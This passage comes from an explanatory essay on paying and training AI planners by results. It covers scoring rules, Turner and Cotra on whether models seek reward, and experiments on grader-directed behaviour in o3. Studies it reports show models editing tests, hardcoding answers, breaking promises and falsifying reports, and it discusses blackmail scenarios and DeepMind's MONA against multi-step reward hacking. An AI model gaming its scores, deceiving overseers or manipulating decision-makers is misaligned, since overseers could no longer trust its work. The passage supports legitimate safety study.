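Many clients want a recommendation that they can follow every time. A small change to the Brier score makes this possible when there is a single adviser. The client adds a bonus of 1 if the plan succeeds, so the adviser's expected pay becomes

q − (r − q)² − q(1 − q) = q² − (r − q)²

An honest forecast still has the highest expected payment, which is now q². The consultant expects 0.36 from the appointments and 0.01 from the evening session, so he recommends the appointments. Othman and Sandholm found this rule for decisions with two possible outcomes.

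Oesterheld and Conitzer work out which other payments have this effect. In their model, the expert recommends an action and predicts its outcome, the client always follows the recommendation, and the client pays according to the prediction and the outcome. The expert can affect the outcome only through the recommendation. If the client has no private information, their theorem says that, apart from some edge cases, a payment gives the expert no reason to lie exactly when it has the form

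payment = F(m) + f(m) × (y − m)

Here m is the payoff the expert predicts for the client, and y is the payoff the client actually gets. F is a convex function, meaning its slope never falls as m increases, and f(m) is its slope at m, which cannot be negative. Oesterheld and Conitzer interpret f(m) as a number of shares in the client's project, each worth 1 per unit of the client's payoff. Any payment that works gives or sells the expert such shares.

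The Brier score with a bonus has F(m) = m² and f(m) = 2m. A consultant who predicts 0.6 in effect buys 1.2 shares for a total of 0.36. He gains 0.84 if the plan succeeds and loses 0.36 if it fails. The price rises as he buys, so he stops when it reaches what he thinks a share is worth, and the client can infer his forecast from the number he bought. A client who needs only the recommendation can give him a fixed percentage of the profit, as Chen and colleagues also suggest, but then the client can't tell from his choice how well he expects the plan to do.

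Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the payment can strictly reward honesty about the recommended action's expected payoff, but not about other features of its outcome, such as how widely the payoff might vary. If the consultant earned extra for correctly predicting the variation in waiting times, he would favour plans whose waiting times were easy to predict. The client also mustn't let an expert hold a negative number of shares, as a short-seller does, because the expert would then profit if the project failed.

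Similarly, when a client has several experts and each might know something that could overturn the others' advice, she can't pay them according to how much they change her mind. If a consultant would expect the same payoff for the clinic after either of two possible findings, he must expect the same pay for reporting either one, even if one confirms the manager's existing plan and the other overturns it.

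### Whether a good recommender needs a stake

The consultant may hold zero shares, because a flat fee gives him no reason to lie, but then he also has no reason to name the best plan. He must hold a positive number of shares for the best recommendation to earn him strictly more than a worse one. Under the theorem's conditions, then, an adviser whose pay favours good recommendations must have a stake in the results.

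The consultant's shares pay even when the manager picks someone else's plan, unlike a result score that is zero for unused plans. Suppose his plan has a mean result of 0.6 and a rival's has 0.9. With shares, he would lose money by talking the manager out of the rival's plan, so he has no incentive to push his worse one. But if the means are reversed, he still gains by deceiving the manager into choosing his better plan. A false sentence that raises its chance of adoption from 30% to 80% gains him 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.15 per share, compared with 0.45 under a score that is zero for unused plans.

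They also reward interfering with the results, for example by persuading reception to register patients late. The theorem doesn't cover this, because the expert in it does nothing after making the recommendation.

A client can avoid shares if she can judge the recommendation by something the recommendation doesn't affect. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes a score that compares a recommendation with an outside outcome, whether or not the client follows it. For example, the weather shows whether advice to take an umbrella was good, even if the client left the umbrella at home. The score fails when the client always follows the advice and sees only the result of the chosen action, as the clinic usually does.

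*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes making two or more forecasters compete in a zero-sum game, in which one can gain only what another loses. If two equally informed forecasters are honest, each expects to get zero whichever plan the manager chooses, so neither gains by steering her. She can then choose the best plan every time. The protection is weaker if one forecaster knows more than the other about a particular plan. He expects to win if the manager picks that plan, so he is tempted to steer her towards it, as the trader was with solar and wind.

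Paying for judged work also avoids shares, since the consultant's fee depends on an evaluator's opinion of the plan. But he then earns more only for merits the evaluator can recognise, and the manager may have hired him for knowledge that nobody else at the clinic has.

### Advisers who want a particular decision

Advisers often care what the client decides. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, uses the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park if rain is unlikely and otherwise rent a banquet hall. She asks the local weather forecaster, who is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback.

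Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the chance of rain is above 40%, the forecaster believes it is 30%, and the kickback is worth 0.2 on the scale of the Brier score. Reporting 41% raises his expected penalty by only 0.11², or about 0.012, and gets him the 0.2, so he lies. Boutilier proposes a *compensation rule*, under which the mayor could pay the forecaster 0.2 whenever she chooses the park. He then gets 0.2 either way, so his earnings depend only on the accuracy of his forecast.

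The mayor has to know how much the forecaster stands to gain. Boutilier shows that if she knows this only roughly, there are limits on how far the forecaster would misreport and how much worse her decision could be. The example is also easier than the clinic's problem, because the mayor can observe the rain whichever venue she chooses.

An outside interest can also outweigh a share in the results. If a software company offers the consultant 0.2 to recommend its scheduling program, and recommending the better plan would earn him only 0.1 more from his shares, he will recommend the software.

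### Paying for work that the client can't see

These theories mostly assume that the adviser has already formed his beliefs. In practice he has to spend time studying the clinic, and the manager may not know how much he studied. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, consider a client who never learns what information an expert could have obtained or what it would have cost him. They look for the payment scheme that minimises the client's worst-case shortfall from the ideal arrangement.

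Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) showed that a measure is worth including in a pay contract if it gives information about the worker's effort that the existing measures don't, which is known as the *informativeness principle*. If a flu outbreak lengthens waits across the city, the waits at neighbouring clinics help to separate the consultant's work from bad luck, so the contract should take them into account. An administrator's opinion of his plan can also add information to the measured results. On this principle, the manager should usually base pay on both judged work and results.

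Adding a measure can also do harm if the job has several parts. Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), argued that strong rewards for the parts that are easy to measure draw effort away from the rest. In one of their examples, teachers paid by their pupils' test scores might neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In some cases the employer does best to pay a fixed wage, even if she can measure part of the work accurately. A consultant whose pay depends on waiting times may ignore whether the door nurse orders too many blood tests. If his pay depends on an administrator's opinion of his report, he may spend his time on the charts she likes and skip the interviews with receptionists.

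### Accountability for process and for outcomes

Psychologists have compared people who expect to answer for how they reached a judgement with people who expect to answer for whether it was right. In *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality* (1996), Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates reported two experiments in which people judged probabilities. Accountability for the procedure improved some aspects of their judgement, while accountability for the outcome brought little benefit and could make judgements noisier. Results like these led many researchers to favour process accountability.

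A much longer experiment found the opposite. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), Welton Chang, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to be held accountable for their reasoning, their accuracy, both, or neither. The accountable forecasters were more accurate than those accountable for neither, and those accountable for accuracy were more accurate than those accountable for reasoning. This last gap grew over time.

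Feedback is a likely reason for the difference. Forecasters in a ten-month tournament can see which of their methods work and change them, while participants in a short experiment have little chance to learn from results. Tournament forecasters accountable for process, though, shared knowledge in ways that made their readers more accurate. Forecasters accountable for both were more accurate than those accountable only for process, and shared knowledge better than those accountable only for outcomes.

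The tournament is evidence for scoring by results, but only where forecasters can't influence the results. Its questions were about world events, so forecasters could raise their scores only by forecasting better. A consultant whose pay depends on waiting times can earn more by giving better advice, but also by influencing the manager, the staff or the records.

### Commissions

Financial advisers often do have that influence. An adviser on commission earns money when a client buys a product, much as Cursor's Tab model scored points when a programmer accepted its suggestion. The commission may not depend on how well the product later serves the client.

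In *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (2017), Santosh Anagol, Shawn Cole and Shayak Sarkar sent trained people posing as customers to life insurance agents in India and recorded the advice. The agents overwhelmingly recommended policies that paid them high commissions, even though other products were strictly better for the customers. They also tended to agree with customers' mistaken beliefs. When a new rule required agents to disclose their commission on one type of product, they switched to recommending products with high commissions that they didn't have to disclose.

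The study had no comparison group of advisers who earned only fees, so it doesn't show how much of the bad advice a different form of pay would prevent. Evidence from Canada suggests that some of it would remain. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (2021), by Juhani Linnainmaa, Brian Melzer and Alessandro Previtero, compared advisers' own investments with those of their clients. Like their clients, the advisers traded often, chased past returns and bought expensive funds, and their returns were about as poor. They kept investing this way after leaving the industry, when they no longer had clients to impress. These advisers seem to have believed their own advice, so a flat fee wouldn't have corrected it.

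### Scoring forecasts before the event

Results sometimes come too late to be useful, or never come. Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad and colleagues proposed *reciprocal scoring* for such cases in a 2021 paper of that name. It pays forecasters for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say about the same question. If the groups can't communicate, the obvious way to predict the other group's answer is to work out the best answer. In an experiment on questions with known answers, forecasters under reciprocal scoring were about as accurate as those under an ordinary proper scoring rule. The researchers then used the method to estimate how different policies would affect deaths from COVID-19, a question that no single outcome could settle.

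*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* (2023) develops a related method in which forecasters report one after another. After each report, the market closes with a fixed probability. All but the last few forecasters are paid according to how closely their report matches the final one, and the last few get a flat fee. Because later forecasters can see earlier reports, a forecaster might give a false report to mislead the person whose forecast will decide his pay. If later forecasters can't see earlier reports, a forecaster with unusual information may move his forecast towards what everyone already believes. Much of the design is meant to reduce these two incentives.

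Both methods produce scores before a plan is carried out. If the clinic paid two consultants according to how well each predicted the other's forecast for a plan, neither's pay would depend on the plan being carried out. But both could be paid in full for forecasts that rest on the same mistake, such as assuming that the clinic's nurses can order blood tests.

### Differences between pay and training

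The results about expected pay apply directly to a model trained on the same scores. If lying about an untried plan raises the expected score, training will reinforce the lie once the model has produced it. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) tested this with simulated agents that reported to a decision market. When the market chose actions at random in a way that rewarded accuracy, the agents quickly learned to report accurately. When it followed an exploitable fixed rule, they learned to manipulate it, although the decisions were often still surprisingly good.

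A consultant on a fixed fee may still do careful work because he takes pride in it or wants to be hired again, but a model that gets the same score for every plan learns nothing, since each score minus the baseline is zero. The fixed wage that Holmström and Milgrom sometimes recommend therefore has no equivalent in model training.

People can also act on a payment scheme as soon as they understand it. The Indian insurance agents could find out which policies paid best without making thousands of trial sales. A model in training, by contrast, may take a long time to try a loophole that a consultant would spot in his contract.

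Risk also matters for different reasons in pay and in training. Most people dislike uncertain pay, so a client who pays by noisy results has to offer more on average to attract them. That cost is central to Holmström's theory. Training has no risk aversion to compensate, but noisy scores increase the number of examples needed to tell good plans from lucky ones. The informativeness principle is still useful there, because a measure that removes some of the luck reduces that number.

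Reputation makes evidence from human advisers harder to apply to AI. A consultant paid for a report that evaluators rate highly still has a stake in the plan's results, because he may lose his next contract if it fails badly. Experiments on process accountability therefore compare people who mostly care about being right already. A model trained only on advance scores gets no later penalty for a failed plan unless its developers add one.

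## Whether training on results makes a planner want its plans carried out

Suppose training on results has taught the clinic's planner to open every plan with another clinic's success story. If this is only a habit, the planner will keep doing it no matter who reads the plan, and the manager can learn to skip the first paragraph. If the planner is aiming to get its plan carried out, it will look for whatever works on this manager. That could include methods that never came up in training, such as writing to the receptionists without telling her.

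To say that a planner *wants* something means here that it chooses what to do according to whether it expects that thing to follow, in unfamiliar situations as well as familiar ones. It implies nothing about feelings. The worry that training on results produces a planner that wants its plans carried out rests on four claims:

1. Result scores are higher when somebody carries out the plan and when the execution goes well.
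2. Training finds behaviour that brings this about, and strengthens it.
3. In a capable model, this behaviour comes from an internal aim to have its plans carried out.
4. The aim persists in situations where it no longer raises the score.

Whether the first claim is true depends on how the developers compute the score. The other claims depend on what training does to a model, which is harder to find out.

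### What the planner has to try first

Training can strengthen persuasive writing only if the planner sometimes produces it. But even a planner that only fills in a form with appointment times and staff numbers could learn to propose cheap plans if managers adopt those more often.

Suppose instead that the planner writes freely, and one plan in 1,000 contains an invented success story. The chance that at least one such story appears is about 33% in 400 plans and more than 99.99% in 10,000. Once a story appears and helps a plan get adopted, training can make such stories more common. A planner that would write to the receptionists once in a billion plans will almost certainly never do so in 10,000, so training would have no instance of that behavior to reinforce.

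What a model has read affects what it tries. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by copying the expected answers into its code, and the prompt hinted at both tricks. They first trained one version on about 56,000 invented documents that described this kind of cheating favourably. That version learned to cheat faster and more reliably, and nearly every run was cheating after 10 to 15 training steps. Language models have also read many advertisements and sales letters, so a planner probably starts with many persuasive techniques that training can strengthen.

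An elaborate scheme is unlikely to arise by chance alone, but a planner that already aimed to have its plans adopted could work one out. So it matters a good deal whether the persuasive writing comes from such an aim.

### Turner's argument about reward

AI researchers have mostly argued about a related question, whether trained models come to want reward itself. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that they generally don't. In one of his examples, a person eats pizza with friends, and the brain's reward makes the thoughts that led to the pizza, such as "the pizza shop is nearby", more likely next time. The person wasn't thinking about reward, so there was no thought about reward to strengthen.

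Turner also imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the robot's computations at that moment, which concern trash and cans. The robot may later work out what the button does, but its training hasn't made it want the button pressed. It might even avoid pressing the button, because doing so would train it to press buttons instead of putting trash away.

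Training selects for models that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that such models need not seek reward. Evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people don't spend their lives trying to have as many descendants as possible. Selecting for reward also selects equally for whatever goes along with it. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

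Turner's argument gives reason to doubt that training produces a planner that wants a high score, but much less reason to doubt that it produces one that wants its plans carried out. Adoption regularly comes before a high score, as trash going into the can comes before the button press. Turner expects agents to end up pursuing something that accompanied reward in training, and adoption, shorter waits and a pleased manager are all candidates. Training on clinic plans alone does little to determine which of these the planner will pursue.

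More varied training might make a planner more likely to want its plans adopted. If it writes plans for clinics, farms and software teams, shorter waits raise its score only on the clinic plans, while adoption can raise its score on all of them. The score itself is also common to all these tasks. Turner acknowledged that training on a broad range of tasks could strengthen reward-directed thinking from many directions, but added that it would select equally hard for doing the tasks.

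### Replies to Turner

Turner's essay covers policy gradient methods, and he said he hadn't analysed how pretraining on text would affect his conclusions. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on an online forum, the writer gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Even a simple training method can produce a model that has learned to plan ahead for reward, so we can't infer what a model does from the simplicity of its training method.

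Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, because language models already know what reward is when reinforcement learning begins and so may have thoughts about reward that training could strengthen. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a model that reliably picks reward over completing its task. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to nudge a model step by step towards rewriting its own reward function. The model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

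Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, made the opposing case in Cold Takes' *Appendices*, which accompany a 2022 essay on AI takeover. She imagines a company that uses human feedback to train a model called Alex on many kinds of tasks. The people who rate its work have blind spots, so Alex can score higher by exploiting them than by being honest. Cotra thinks that when tasks vary a lot, Alex will do better by working out how to get the most reward from each one than by following rules of thumb. Alex might start doing this almost immediately, because it had read about reinforcement learning before its training began.

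Cotra's argument is about what scores best, while Turner's is about which of several motives that score equally well a model will acquire. They disagree most directly about whether wanting reward has a real advantage in training. For a planner, that depends partly on how often the plan that pleases the manager differs from a good plan. If they rarely differ, a planner that simply cares about short waits will score almost as well as one that wants reward.

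### Four motives that look alike in training

A planner that writes persuasive plans could want a high score, want its plan adopted, want shorter waits, or just have a habit of writing that way. All four can lead to the same plan during training, but they could lead to different behavior in situations that training didn't cover.

| Motive | Past decisions show that the manager rejects success stories | A colleague's plan would shorten waits more | The planner believes nobody will score this plan |
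|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a high score | Leaves the story out | Argues for its own plan, if only that can earn it a score | Has no reason to argue for any plan |
| Wants its plan adopted | Leaves the story out | Argues for its own plan | Argues for its own plan |
| Wants shorter waits | Leaves the story out | Recommends the colleague's plan | Recommends the best plan |
| Has a habit of persuasive writing | Puts the story in | Praises its own plan as usual | Praises its own plan as usual |

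Another test would be whether a planner proposes registering patients late, which shortens the recorded wait but not the real one. A planner that wants a high score has a reason to propose this, while one that wants patients to wait less doesn't. But a planner that wants shorter waits may still mislead the manager for the patients' sake if it is convinced that its plan is the best one.

These tests are harder to run than they look in the table. A planner may have several motives at once, and its behaviour depends on what it believes, so a planner that suspects a test may behave as the testers would like. Cotra points out that a model with some lasting goal would try to score well, since a high score makes it more likely that future models will resemble it. A planner that wants its plans carried out for years to come might therefore behave in training just like one that cares only about its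 score. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* adds that most existing ways of describing a model's character rely on its behaviour in familiar situations or on improvised probing, and neither is good at separating competing motives.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

One recent experiment comes close to the test in the last column of the table. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about the *grader*, the automated process that scores their outputs. They trained two copies of the same model on invented memos, news articles and other documents. In one set of documents, OpenAI's grader preferred one style of programming and users preferred another. The other set reversed the preferences. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers measured

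gap = (rate of a style when the grader prefers it and users don't) − (rate of that style when users prefer it and the grader doesn't)

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader more than the users. The documents have to give the grader and the users opposing preferences, because a model that reads only about the grader's preference may infer that users share it. Højmark and colleagues put the preferences in documents instead of the prompt partly because a capable model might recognise a prompt as a test. They first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it mostly identified that party correctly. The exception was a model trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

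They then studied saved copies of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run meant to improve its abilities, which included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then found it needed the tool to finish a programming job. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the job and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty, or the reverse.

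Late in the training run, the model broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the job, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. The figures for an early copy were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second task, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern. On questions of programming style, averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the grader's influence on the model also grew during training, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. When they set two of the others against each other, the gap between those two changed little.

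Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned to pass programming tests by editing the test files. On short programming tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 15 and 2.

A fixed habit doesn't explain these results well. The two copies of the late o3 model had the same history until they read different documents about the grader, and those documents changed whether they kept a promise. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model act on its beliefs about what earns a score. It doesn't quite contradict Turner, whose definition of a reward optimiser requires choosing reward *without* finishing the task, because the grader in the promise experiment rewarded finishing it.

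Højmark and colleagues also can't tell whether the model valued the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The o3 results come from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short pieces of programming. A planner that turned out like this model would push for adoption only while it believed adoption raised its score.

### Rewarded cheating and behaviour elsewhere

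Jose and Stastny tested whether training on a faulty score affects behaviour outside the task. After the programming problems, they put their models in unrelated situations. In one, an AI trading assistant learns that its firm will expand the AI's role if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and it can fabricate a violation. In another, the model can use blackmail to stop the installation of a system that would detect misbehaviour. They averaged these results with eight measures from simulated conversations to get a single score, where a higher number means worse behaviour.

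Models that learned to cheat on the programming tests got worse on this average, while models that never learned to cheat did not. If the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but its average stayed close to that of the models that never did. The effect of rewarding cheating on a model's conduct elsewhere therefore depended on how the prompt framed it. This fix may not be dependable, since Jose and Stastny report that another group found no measurable benefit from such prompts in the models it tested.

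The invented documents made things worse. Models that had read them before training scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on the average, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that hadn't. Yet the documents seemed to have worked before the programming training, when the model described cheating as compatible with good behaviour and held to this even when an opponent argued against it. Interviewing a planner about its aims may therefore be a poor way to predict how it will behave after further training.

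In both experiments, the models did the work themselves instead of only writing plans for others, and a program checked the work. The models therefore didn't have to persuade a manager or get staff to cooperate. Neither experiment measured whether a model cares about what happens after its episode ends. The experiments make it more plausible that scoring by results can change a model's motives, but they don't show that a planner would come to want its plans carried out.

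### When adoption stops raising the score

If the planner does acquire this aim and the developers then switch to advance scores, training would not necessarily remove the aim. Adoption would no longer affect the score, and the update rule, on average, neither strengthens nor weakens a behaviour that makes no difference to the score. The planner's persuasiveness would fade if the evaluator marked it down, or if other changes in training happened to overwrite it.

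Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, used small agents in mazes to study how long learned preferences last. An agent earned 1 point for reaching an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, and lost 0.1 points for every other move. Twelve agents trained on one object each. Another 96 trained in two stages, each with its own goal object. Each stage lasted three million moves. Brown and Young then put every agent in mazes with two objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen, and recorded which it reached first, repeating the test 100 times for each of 276 pairs.

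The training did not require agents to have consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects. Even so, for 89.73% of held-out pairs, giving each object a single number correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often. Agents also continued to value colours and shapes from the first stage after the second stage stopped rewarding them. If the two goal objects shared a colour or shape, agents valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature.

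This supports the idea that an aim can outlast the score that produced it, but the second stage was a weak test. Its mazes contained only the new goal object, so agents never lost points for pursuing the old one. These agents were also far simpler than a language model and had no knowledge of their own training.

Penalties might not remove the aim either. Cotra argues that if Alex loses reward whenever people discover that it has cheated, it may learn to cheat only when they are unlikely to find out. A planner could likewise learn to mislead only the managers whose decisions the developers don't check. She says she would be more optimistic if researchers could repeatedly predict cases where training rewards one behaviour and the model learns a different one. Brown and Young made a small start on this by predicting agents' preferences from their training history, although only in mazes.

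### Whether an advance score prevents the aim

If developers score plans only in advance, training never rewards the planner for getting a plan adopted. A planner that writes one plan per episode then learns by *myopic training*, in which each action is reinforced only by its own immediate score. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that myopic training need not produce myopic thinking. Rohin Shah defended this kind of training against Ngo's other objections but agreed with him on this point. He thought it was not particularly likely to make generally intelligent systems think myopically.

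Ngo gave the example of a supervisor who approves of actions if she expects them to lead to more berries. A model can please her only by working out which actions lead to berries, and these may include indirect steps such as gaining power. Shah replied that the supervisor would disapprove if she saw the model trying to take over the world to collect berries. But Ngo and Shah agreed that the model may have to think ahead. The clinic administrator likewise rewards thinking three months ahead if she scores plans by how much she expects them to shorten waits.

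A planner can think about the future without caring what happens in it, but Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that training may lead it to care. Accurate expectations about the future help a planner predict what its evaluator will think, because the evaluator's expectations have some connection with what will happen. The planner's expectations are therefore correlated with its score, and Byrnes expects it to come to care about some of the things it predicts.

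The clinic administrator, for example, gives higher scores to plans she thinks the staff will follow. A planner that prefers plans it expects people to carry out will do well in training, even though nobody carries out a plan before its score is final.

Byrnes accepts that training would discourage a planner from giving up some of its immediate score for the sake of later results. But when the same actions improve both, each update can strengthen the planner's concern for the future. He worries about unfamiliar situations where the same actions no longer improve both, because a capable planner might do serious harm before it is corrected. His argument assumes an AI that learns somewhat as a human brain does during a lifetime, and so tends to keep the first set of values that accounts for its past rewards. He says the argument might not apply to language models.

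Holden Karnofsky agrees that advance scoring could lead to this problem, but considers it noticeably less likely than the problems that come from directly reinforcing the pursuit of unintended outcomes. A planner scored on results is rewarded when it misleads the manager and can improve with practice, whereas one scored in advance can practise only on the evaluator. Byrnes allows that training on results may be even worse, but doesn't think this makes advance scoring safe.

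Højmark and colleagues' results suggest that advance scoring leaves at least one of the four motives in place, since the planner can still aim to please whoever scores it. Such a planner would flatter the administrator but have no reason to pressure the manager or the receptionists once the score was final.

Jose and Stastny's results partly support Karnofsky. Behaviour outside the task got worse only in runs that rewarded cheating. But some of the models that didn't cheat were trained on the same programming problems with the loopholes closed, and they too were scored on whether their code passed the tests. The damage therefore seems to have come from rewarding cheating, not from checking results as such. If a planner could raise its result score only by writing better plans, that score might be no more likely than an advance score to give it bad motives. The clinic's waiting times aren't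 such a score, because a plan could also improve them by registering patients late.

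## Myopic training with an overseer's approval

Under the myopic training that Ngo and Shah debated, an action gets no credit for its later effects. This removes a planner's incentive to arrange for next month's records to be falsified, but also its incentive to run a survey that would improve next month's plan. *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), by researchers at Google DeepMind, keeps the myopic training and adds an overseer's opinion of where each action is likely to lead.

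### Three ways to score an action

Imagine an agent that takes a series of actions and receives a reward after each one. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and with the expected rewards for everything the agent does afterwards:

ordinary score = r₁ + E[γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁ is the reward for the action itself, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards for the next two actions, and E[…] is the expected value. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. Setting γ to 0 removes everything after r₁ and leaves the myopic score:

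myopic score = r₁

MONA adds an *approval reward*, A:

MONA score = r₁ + A

A is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. It can come from a person, a model trained on people's judgements or a fixed rule, but the overseer must give it before seeing what the action leads to.

To train a language model this way, the developers split each recorded sequence into single actions, add the overseer's approval to each action's reward, and apply the usual update to each action as a separate episode.

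Grading every step doesn't have this effect by itself, because in ordinary reinforcement learning, high grades for later steps still count towards earlier ones. The agent can therefore learn to use its early steps to make high grades easier to get.

### A clinic example with two proposals

Suppose the clinic's planner makes one proposal in January and another in February. The staff act on each proposal at once, and the reward is the number of minutes by which that month's recorded wait falls below 50. The planner has three options in January. The figures are invented, and those for February assume that the planner then makes whichever proposal earns the most reward.

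| January proposal | Cut in January | Cut in February | Approval | Ordinary score | Myopic score | MONA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel this month's staff training | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | **3** | 4 |
| Log when patients arrive | 0 | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | **7** |
| Have nurses register patients instead of reception | 0 | 15 | 2 | **15** | 0 | 2 |

Logging arrivals allows a better timetable in February. Moving registration to the nurses means the planner can then propose the trick from plan C, which is to delay registration until a nurse is free so that the recorded wait falls but the real wait doesn't. The trick needs both proposals because reception, in this example, can't see when a nurse is free.

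Ordinary training favours the trick, myopic training favours cancelling the staff training, and MONA favours the log. The overseer hasn't noticed the trick. She gives the nurses' registration a 2 because it looks like harmless tidying up, and this low rating is enough to keep MONA from reinforcing it. She would have to rate it above 7 for MONA to favour it over the log.

The DeepMind researchers call the registration trick *multi-step reward hacking*, an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to earn a high total reward. In *single-step reward hacking*, one undesired action earns a high reward on its own, as when a chatbot tells a user what he wants to hear. MONA is meant to prevent only the multi-step kind.

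### Karnofsky's audited steps

MONA closely resembles Karnofsky's scheme as Byrnes reconstructs it. In that scheme, the model thinks in isolation, though it may read a saved copy of the internet, and then proposes a step. Most steps go ahead, but the developers pause the process for a small share of them so that auditors can judge how sensible the step looks before anyone carries it out. The auditors may compare it with other steps the model could have proposed.

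The training program uses the auditors' judgement to update only the thinking the model has done since its previous step, and treats everything earlier as fixed. If a clinic auditor gave a high mark to delayed registration in February, training would reinforce the thinking that produced this proposal, but would not make the model more likely to move registration to the nurses in January.

This scheme trains the model only on the audits, whereas MONA also allows a measured reward for the current step. Byrnes agrees that the scheme avoids one danger, that a model happens to do something harmful, scores better for it, and gradually learns to do more of it without anyone noticing. But he expects the scheme to train models to write proposals that look better than they are, perhaps with false explanations that the auditors can't check. Karnofsky answers that this habit isn't the kind that leads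 to people losing control of an AI, and Byrnes is inclined to agree.

### What the agent gains from controlling

The DeepMind researchers make the argument precise with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. An agent has an incentive to control something if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards the action's score.

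*MONA* proves in Theorem 3.1 that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every state from its action to the end of the episode, and every reward along the way. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only the state its action directly produces, the immediate reward and the approval. Its action still affects later states and rewards, but those rewards don't count towards the action's score, and neither they nor the later states affect anything that does.

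The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer, and the overseer may also make mistakes without being told anything false. In a podcast interview with David Lindner of the DeepMind team, Filan (2025) raised an example he remembered from Ngo. An AI is writing a book, and a person judges the first paragraph by imagining how the book will continue. If she foresees that the book will sell well but not that it will turn into propaganda for AI, she will approve a paragraph that leads to the propaganda, and so reward a plan for the whole book even though she is grading only one paragraph.

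The theorem describes incentives and doesn't guarantee behaviour. A model might still prepare a long scheme because of motives it acquired in some other way.

### Writing tests, then code

The DeepMind team compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in several settings. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in how far back the training program applied them.

In one setting, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, solved short programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, each with an input and the expected output, and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of Gemini scored the tests from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct, ignoring whether they covered enough different cases. The score for the code was the share of the model's own tests that the code passed, minus a small penalty for length. The test score had a tenth of the weight of the code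 score.

Gemini already solved such problems well, so to leave room for improvement, the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions. They used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times with different random choices, such as the order of the problems.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. On a list-sorting problem, it tested its code only on the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and its code returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent's code sorted the list. The ordinary agent got the higher score in training, but the MONA agent did much better on thorough tests the researchers had withheld.

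The agents began to differ before the training scores showed any cheating. One problem was to capitalise the first and last letter of every word in a text. After 300 to 400 steps, the ordinary agent's tests each contained at most one word, while the MONA agent also tried whole sentences.

An example with invented numbers shows why the ordinary agent learned to write trivial tests. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both score 0.9 for correctness, and the code passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. If we ignore the length penalty, ordinary training credits the test-writing step with 0.09 + 0.6 = 0.69 for thorough tests and 0.09 + 1 = 1.09 for trivial ones. MONA credits it with 0.09 in both cases.

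With these numbers, MONA neither rewards nor discourages trivial tests. Filan asked Lindner about this, since trivial tests are the easiest to write. Lindner replied that the model had little tendency to write them at the start and that nothing in MONA would strengthen that tendency. He thought the copy of Gemini that scored the tests probably favoured thorough ones slightly, although its instructions were to check correctness. He thought this was probably the main reason the MONA agent avoided trivial tests. The team hadn't tried rewarding correctness alone.

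Lindner considers this slight preference realistic, because a person who couldn't judge the tests properly would still find ten identical ones strange. The result therefore depends partly on the overseer having some sense of what useful preparation looks like, although the ordinary agent had the same overseer and still cheated.

The agents sometimes found a single-step hack as well. They wrote code that listed every test input and returned the expected answer for each, without solving the problem. MONA isn't designed to prevent this, and the researchers discouraged it with the length penalty.

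### Deciding on loans

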